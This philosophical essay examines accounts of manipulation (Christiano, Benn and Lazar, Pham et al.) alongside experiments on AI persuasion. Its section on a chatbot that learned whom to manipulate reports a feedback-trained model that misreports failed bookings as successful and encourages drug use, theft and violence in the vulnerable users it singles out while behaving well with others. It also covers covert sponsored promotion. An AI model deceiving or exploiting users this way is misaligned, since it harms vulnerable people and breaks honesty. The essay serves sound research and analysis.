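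Benn and Lazar argue that stochastic manipulation does not gravely wrong even the people it succeeds on. Suppose a campaigner manipulates Ben by a method that is almost certain to work. She also tries a method with a one-in-a-thousand chance on Carl and Dora, and it happens to work on Carl but not on Dora. A failed attempt is almost as wrong as a successful one with the same odds, so if she had wronged Carl as seriously as Ben, she would have wronged Dora nearly as seriously too. But Dora's complaint is clearly much weaker than Ben's, so Carl's must be weaker as well.

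This argument depends on the premise that success adds little to the wrong. Someone could reject that premise because Carl lost something and Dora did not. Benn and Lazar grant that the damage to Carl's autonomy is as great as the damage to Ben's, and say only that the campaigner showed Carl less disrespect.

They share Christiano's concern about unequal power, but their structural objection does not require anyone to intend or welcome what an algorithm does. They could object to the video service's power over what millions of people believe about crime even if nobody at the service ever found out about it. But this objection does not explain why the service manipulates people, because power can be excessive without being manipulative.

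Benn and Lazar also think that the worst manipulation online comes from people who get their audience through recommenders. This fits Christiano's account well. If a candidate's staff noticed that the video service had a frightened audience and bought advertisements there with misleading crime figures, they would meet his knowing-use condition, even though nobody intended the recommender to create the fear.

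Pham, Rubel and Castro, in *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, argue that someone can manipulate a group without necessarily manipulating any of its members. Their main example is the 2010 election in Trinidad and Tobago, where Cambridge Analytica promoted a protest movement called "Do So!" that encouraged young people not to vote. The firm was working for the side that Indo-Caribbean voters tended to support. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, later explained that the firm had expected young Indo-Caribbeans to vote anyway, because their parents would tell them to, while young Afro-Caribbeans stayed at home. He claimed a difference in youth turnout of about 40 percent and a swing of about 6 percent. But Nix was giving a sales presentation, and Pham and colleagues say it is unclear whether such methods work at all.

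Pham and colleagues adapt Klenk's carelessness view to groups. On their view, a manipulator uses a tactic to try to get a group to do something, and disregards whether the tactic reveals any reasons for doing it. The manipulation is "emergent" if it cannot be reduced to the manipulation of individuals, does not depend on which individuals respond, and involves powers that only groups have, such as the power to mobilise.

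Cambridge Analytica did not care which young people stayed at home, but it may still have manipulated some of them. They could see a popular protest, but the firm concealed that it was promoting the protest to help one side win. Those who would have voted if they had known this were relying on a premise that the firm knew to be false. Christiano's original condition seems to cover these people without a separate idea of manipulating a group.

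The group definition can apply to unintended manipulation because, although it still includes a manipulator with an aim, that aim can be modest. The video service wants its users to watch more and disregards whether its recommendations give them any reason to, so it meets the basic definition even before the analyst's report. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt go further in another chapter of the same collection. As Jongepier and Klenk summarise it, they hold that manipulation by systems that maximise engagement is more like collective action, and that nobody can trace it to any one person's intentions.

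### A chatbot that learned whom to manipulate

The video service is an invented example, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced something similar with a chatbot in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been safety-trained. Without telling it to manipulate anyone, they repeatedly had it talk to simulated users, collected the users' approval or disapproval, and trained it towards replies that users liked.

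The researchers used about 128,000 opening prompts. Some 76,800 were for therapy-like conversations, and 25,600 were for users wondering whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking. The rest were split equally between bookings, such as travel, and political questions. A copy of the same Llama model played the users, except that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini supplied the feedback in the conversations about harmful choices.

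Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. For example, users tended to disapprove when the chatbot admitted that a booking had failed, so it learned to say the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or commit violence.

In these runs, all the users gave feedback the model could exploit. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Some users had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded harmful encouragement. The others seemed independent and did not reward it. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from these hints and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving properly with everyone else. The manipulative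 models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety training did little to reduce the behaviour, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to single out vulnerable users without anyone asking it to. It cannot show how many real people would reward such replies, or how easily a model would recognise those people, because the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble and wrote the users' vulnerability into both the backgrounds and the feedback.

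Suppose that a company trained a chatbot on real users in this way and unknowingly got the same result. On the intention-free view, the chatbot would be manipulating people, since it would encourage dependent users because this had won their approval. The same would be true on Klenk's injustice account if the users had a right to better treatment, which is easiest to accept in the case of the false booking. On Klenk's older account, the company would probably be manipulative, because it chose its training method to win approval rather than to give users reasons. On Christiano's account, the company would not be manipulating anyone until it found out and carried on. Results like these make it harder for a company to claim ignorance, but a company with grounds for suspicion does not necessarily welcome the effect.

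The chatbot itself might also meet Christiano's knowing-use condition, since it had received the error message, which the user had not seen, when it told the user that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues let their models reason in a hidden scratchpad, they found some signs of strategic manipulation, but the models mostly produced distorted justifications for whatever training had rewarded. This is weak evidence that a model knew it was exploiting a flaw, and Christiano writes throughout as if the manipulator were a person or a group of people.

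Benn and Lazar's idea of stochastic manipulation, in which everyone has a small chance of being influenced, fits the result poorly because the chatbot's influence was concentrated on vulnerable users. In a service with a million users, the vulnerable 2 percent would be 20,000 people. A chatbot that misled half of them and nobody else would have an average success rate of only 1 percent, but each vulnerable user would have an even chance of being misled.

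## Who is vulnerable: Christiano's model and the experiments

The researchers had made the users whom that chatbot learned to mislead vulnerable by design. Christiano thinks that whether an act manipulates someone depends on the person it reaches, so he needs to explain why some real citizens are easier to manipulate than others. He points out that the law restricts advertising to children more tightly than advertising to adults, presumably because most adults have learned not to take advertisements at face value.

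Christiano compares Amazon's recommender system, which rarely affects which philosophy books he buys, with one that suggests medical treatments. In the medical example, he believes he urgently needs treatment to stay alive, knows very little about medicine and has to choose quickly, while the company behind the system wants to sell him something expensive. He thinks such a system might nearly determine his choice. A frightened person in a hurry tends to fix on whatever option is in front of him, and the software may be very good at predicting what he will respond to.

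Even this patient need not be manipulated. Conscientious doctors often advise people in his position, and they can present the options to suit his needs rather than their own income. When they do, they are not manipulating him, even if he is too anxious to make a fully rational decision. Someone could design a recommender to do the same. The patient's ignorance and fear make him easy to manipulate, but it takes a seller with a conflicting interest to exploit them.

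Few patients have to face such a seller alone. They can ask people who know more, and most doctors show some restraint with frightened people. Christiano uses a simple model to explain why some citizens have much less of this protection in politics.

### Employers and employees

Christiano's model starts from Downs's rule that people gather information until its marginal cost equals its marginal benefit. If B(q) is the benefit of having an amount q of information and C(q) is the cost of getting it, they stop where B′(q) = C′(q). The benefit can include justice and the common good, so voters in the model need not be selfish.

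Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, rejects a cruder version of the theory, on which political information is almost worthless to a voter because a single vote hardly ever changes the result. If that were right, educated and affluent people would know no more about politics than others, but they know considerably more. Christiano suggests that many citizens want to do their fair share in a common effort, much as people do when they recycle. He attributes differences in their knowledge largely to free information, which people pick up without seeking it for the purpose at hand.

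People need some free information before they can judge what else is worth finding out. Someone who has heard friends talk about where they live, for example, already knows something useful when she starts looking for an apartment. School is another source of free information, since many children learn things only to get good grades and please their elders.

Christiano imagines two groups who mostly socialize among themselves outside work. The employers are businesspeople, lawyers and other professionals who need to know a fair amount about law and politics for their jobs, and who benefit when things go well. They talk to friends and relatives who have learned other things through their own work. The employees do simple work, follow orders and get a steady wage. They have no union and no say in how the firm operates, so their work teaches them little about politics, and their friends and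 relatives are in the same position. They rely on television, social media and whatever catches their attention. In the United States, Christiano adds, they also get worse schooling, because they live in neighbourhoods where property taxes are low.

The marginal rule alone would not explain a lasting gap in information between the groups. If both had the same costs and benefits, the employees would start with less information but keep learning until they caught up. Christiano's argument therefore requires free information to change the costs or perceived benefits of learning more, and he gives reasons to think it does. People who already know a good deal are better at finding reliable sources and can see what they are missing, while people who have rarely found out that their information was wrong see little reason to look for more.

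In Christiano's model, objective manipulation becomes possible because the richer people who pay for most political messages can send selected employees messages that frighten or anger them, or half-truths that seem relevant, and expect many not to notice what is wrong.

Christiano explains the difference entirely by people's jobs, without assuming that some people are innately cleverer. He grants that employees can know their interests and notice when things go badly for them, though they have less idea how the political system is involved. They can also do fairly well by voting for a party that represents them, although politicians respond more to people who know something about policy. The model predicts only broad tendencies, so some unskilled workers will be politically sophisticated.

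The model cannot show that political knowledge protects people from manipulation. A lawyer who learns tax law at work may be no better than a dishwasher at judging a frightening advertisement about crime. Christiano's 2019 paper also discusses sceptics about democracy, who think that citizens with some political knowledge mostly use it for partisan ends. If they are right about even some citizens, knowing more might not protect those citizens from messages that confirm what they already believe. Christiano calls the claim that less informed people are more vulnerable a hypothesis. It needs evidence, and so does the assumption that targeted messages influence people at all.

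### Whether targeted messages move people

Since 2025, several large experiments have measured how far chatbots can change people's political views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of 19 language models, in conversations that covered 707 political issues overall. In the average condition, people's agreement with the model's position was 9.4 points higher on a 100-point scale than in a control group. Written messages of 200 words were less effective than conversation but still moved people by roughly seven points. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original effect.

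Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In the United States, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and the conversations left the two groups 2.9 points apart on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. The gap was 10 points in Canada, with 1,530 participants, and about the same in Poland. Because the chatbots argued in opposite directions, the effect of each was presumably smaller than the gap.

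Chatbots also persuaded people more than ordinary campaign material did. Chen, Kalla and Le ran two experiments with 19,145 people in total for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). In the first, a short campaign video raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, while chatbots raised it by 20.3.

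A shift on an opinion scale may be a poor guide to what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that chatbots using different strategies increased petition signing by 16 to 24 percentage points, but there was no evidence of a correlation between their effects on attitudes and on behaviour.

Tailoring the arguments to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive. In the UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial view and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found that leaving out personalisation made no significant difference, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

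But a campaign can also use data to decide whom to address, which may matter more than what it says to each person. In the UK experiments, people who initially disagreed with the chatbot moved by 15.2 points on average, perhaps partly because they had further to move. In the American experiment, among Harris supporters who were not already certain to vote, the choice of chatbot made a 5.2-point difference to how likely they said they were to vote. Among those who were certain, the difference was only 0.5 points. A campaign that addressed only the uncertain supporters would have a far larger average effect per conversation, even if it said the same things.

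Outside an experiment, a campaign also has to get people to listen. Hackenburg and colleagues, who paid their participants, doubt whether people would sustain demanding political discussions with a chatbot in ordinary life. Lin and colleagues' participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so it is unclear whether a real campaign would have the same effects.

### Whether messages move less informed people more

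Messages can divide citizens into manipulators and the easily manipulated only if they move some people more than others. Christiano therefore needs evidence that compares people who know different amounts about politics.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders, including world champion debaters, in a series of experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The chatbots were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. Their lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue beforehand and 5.4 points among people who knew more.

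This finding concerns the chatbots' lead over human persuaders, not their total effect, so it supports Christiano less than it appears to. If the humans did worse with less informed people, the lead would be larger in that group even if the chatbots moved both groups equally. The finding still suggests that a campaign that replaced its volunteers with chatbots would gain most among less informed voters.

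Lin and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views on the measure, those whose chatbot argued for a yes vote and those whose chatbot argued for a no vote ended up 22.7 points apart. The gap was almost eight times as large as the one for Harris and Trump. This would fit Christiano's model, since most people had probably heard far less about the ballot measure than about the candidates. But the measure also didn't involve lifelong party loyalties, and a difference between topics does not show that the less informed people were the ones who moved.

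In an exploratory analysis, Lin and colleagues looked for traits that predicted how far people would move. The most important trait in Canada was trust in AI, and in Poland it was age, with older people moving less. The analysis included education and political interest but not political knowledge.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested people's resistance more directly. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. For some participants it always argued for the right answer, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. When participants found out after each conversation whether they had been right, they came to follow the good chatbot 67 percent of the time and the bad one only 21 percent. Without this feedback, the bad chatbot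 persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the good one 38 percent. People with a high "need for cognition", who like to think hard, resisted best.

This result fits one part of Christiano's explanation well. He thinks employers learn to judge information partly because their work exposes them to conflicting sources, while employees have seldom been "rudely disillusioned". The experiment suggests that people learn whom to distrust if they find out that they were wrong. Voters rarely find out, whatever their jobs, because nobody can show them what would have happened if the other side had won. That may leave well-informed voters more vulnerable than Christiano expects.

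Inattention might also protect some of the people Christiano worries about. Experimenters pay every participant to read the message, but someone with no interest in politics may scroll past it at home. The least informed citizens could therefore be the hardest to reach, even if they are also the easiest to persuade.

### Persuasion and manipulation

A change in a voter's opinion does not by itself show manipulation. On Christiano's account, the change is wrongful manipulation only if it depends on a flaw in the voter's reasoning that someone knowingly used. A voter who comes to support building more houses because of a good argument has reasoned well, even if a chatbot made the argument.

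According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, the experiments by Lin's team and by Hackenburg's in 2025 both suggest that chatbots persuade less by psychological manipulation than by making many factual claims. There is good evidence for the part about facts. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots not to use facts, the gap between the two groups fell from about 10 points to 4 in Canada and to 2 in Poland. However, Chen and colleagues found that instructions to rely on information made some models more persuasive but GPT-5 much less so.

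But piling up claims can be manipulative if the claims are false or misleading. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 percent of the chatbots' claims as accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent otherwise. Still, most of the persuasion does not seem to have come from false claims. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

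Volume seems to matter more. In the 2026 experiments, elite debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the chatbots wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a chatbot to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The chatbots' advantage may come from giving people more reasons, which is innocent, or from people giving in when they face more claims than they can check. A campaign that relied on people being unable to check its claims would be using a weakness in their reasoning, even if every claim were true.

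The bad advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiment come closer to clear manipulation, because the researchers knew that the arguments led to wrong answers and the participants presumably wanted the right ones. Political questions seldom have such clear right answers.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested a case very like Christiano's bookseller. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". The table shows the share of people who chose a sponsored book, which would be about 20 percent by chance. It also shows the average detection score. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were in fact sponsored, or zero if they noticed nothing.

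| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

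Just putting books at the top had little effect, which supports Christiano's relaxed view of ordinary recommendations, but actively promoting them had a large effect. The techniques most closely associated with success were describing the other books flatly and adding caveats about them. Whoever wrote the chatbot's instructions knew that readers who thought its advice was impartial were relying on a false premise.

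It is less clear that the false premise caused the effect, since correcting it with a warning and labels made no significant difference. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have noticed the labels without applying them to what the chatbot told them.

Christiano's condition also depends on what people would have done without the flaw. The chatbot that promoted books changed the choice of about a third of the participants, compared with the neutral chatbot. Yet most of those who wanted their book still wanted it after the researchers explained the experiment. Before the explanation, between 30 and 39 percent of participants in the various groups preferred their book to a dollar in cash. Afterwards, the figure fell by about five percentage points in the groups whose chatbot promoted books. Participants could not exchange their book for another one, so the results do not show that they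 would have picked it themselves. The results do suggest that the harm was small, as one would expect when participants risked only getting a slightly less suitable novel, but the frightened patient has much more to lose.

### Warnings, schools and unions

Christiano's remedies address different parts of the model. He would require platforms to show everyone some diversity of opinion, much as the Fairness Doctrine once required of American broadcasters. A weaker measure would have platforms warn people about dubious and manipulative material.

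Warnings can help people resist AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that a prompt can make chatbots try to persuade or manipulate people, and that chatbots may present information selectively. This warning roughly halved the change in participants' political opinions. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant further difference. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally, but it might have made people resist good arguments as well as bad ones. It also worked far better than the labels in the bookshop, so a warning may need to explain how the persuasion works as well as disclose it.

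Christiano puts more weight on changing people's circumstances. Better schools in poorer neighbourhoods would give people more free information. Unions or a share in running the firm would do the same, because workers would need to understand law and policy to take part in decisions. They would also practise arguing with people who disagree, and could pass on what they learned to family and friends. Christiano thinks workers have a right to this, since people whose jobs teach them nothing about politics may not know what they are missing.

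He cites Sung Eun Kim and Yotam Margalit (2017) and David MacDonald (2019) for the finding that union members know significantly more about economic and workplace issues than other people in the same jobs. He also cites Michael Becher and Daniel Stegmueller (2020), who found that politicians' usual tendency to respond more to the wealthy does not hold in districts with many union members. Christiano wrote in 2019 that this effect seems to come mainly through voting rather than union money, but he said the research was new and needed further analysis.

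These findings support the link between work and political knowledge, though people who already follow politics may be more likely to join a union. The findings do not show that union members are harder to manipulate. A worker who has learned about trade policy from her union may still believe a false story about immigrants. Christiano also accepts that unions would have to be genuinely democratic to improve their members' political knowledge in the way he hopes.

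Christiano himself raises another objection. A democracy should be impartial between its citizens' values, but reorganising work to improve people's knowledge of economic policy seems to favour economic issues over others. He replies that the legal organisation of economic life matters to the vast majority of people, and that his proposal leaves them free to disagree about how it should be organised.

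Finally, Christiano wants more people to be able to pay for political messages. He mentions a proposal to give citizens vouchers to spend only on associations that represent them. Technology may already have made persuasive messages cheaper to produce. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a small, freely available model could match the persuasiveness of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o once they added a system that picked its most persuasive replies. A tenants' group could probably afford such a model, but it would still have to pay to reach as many voters as a wealthy campaign does.
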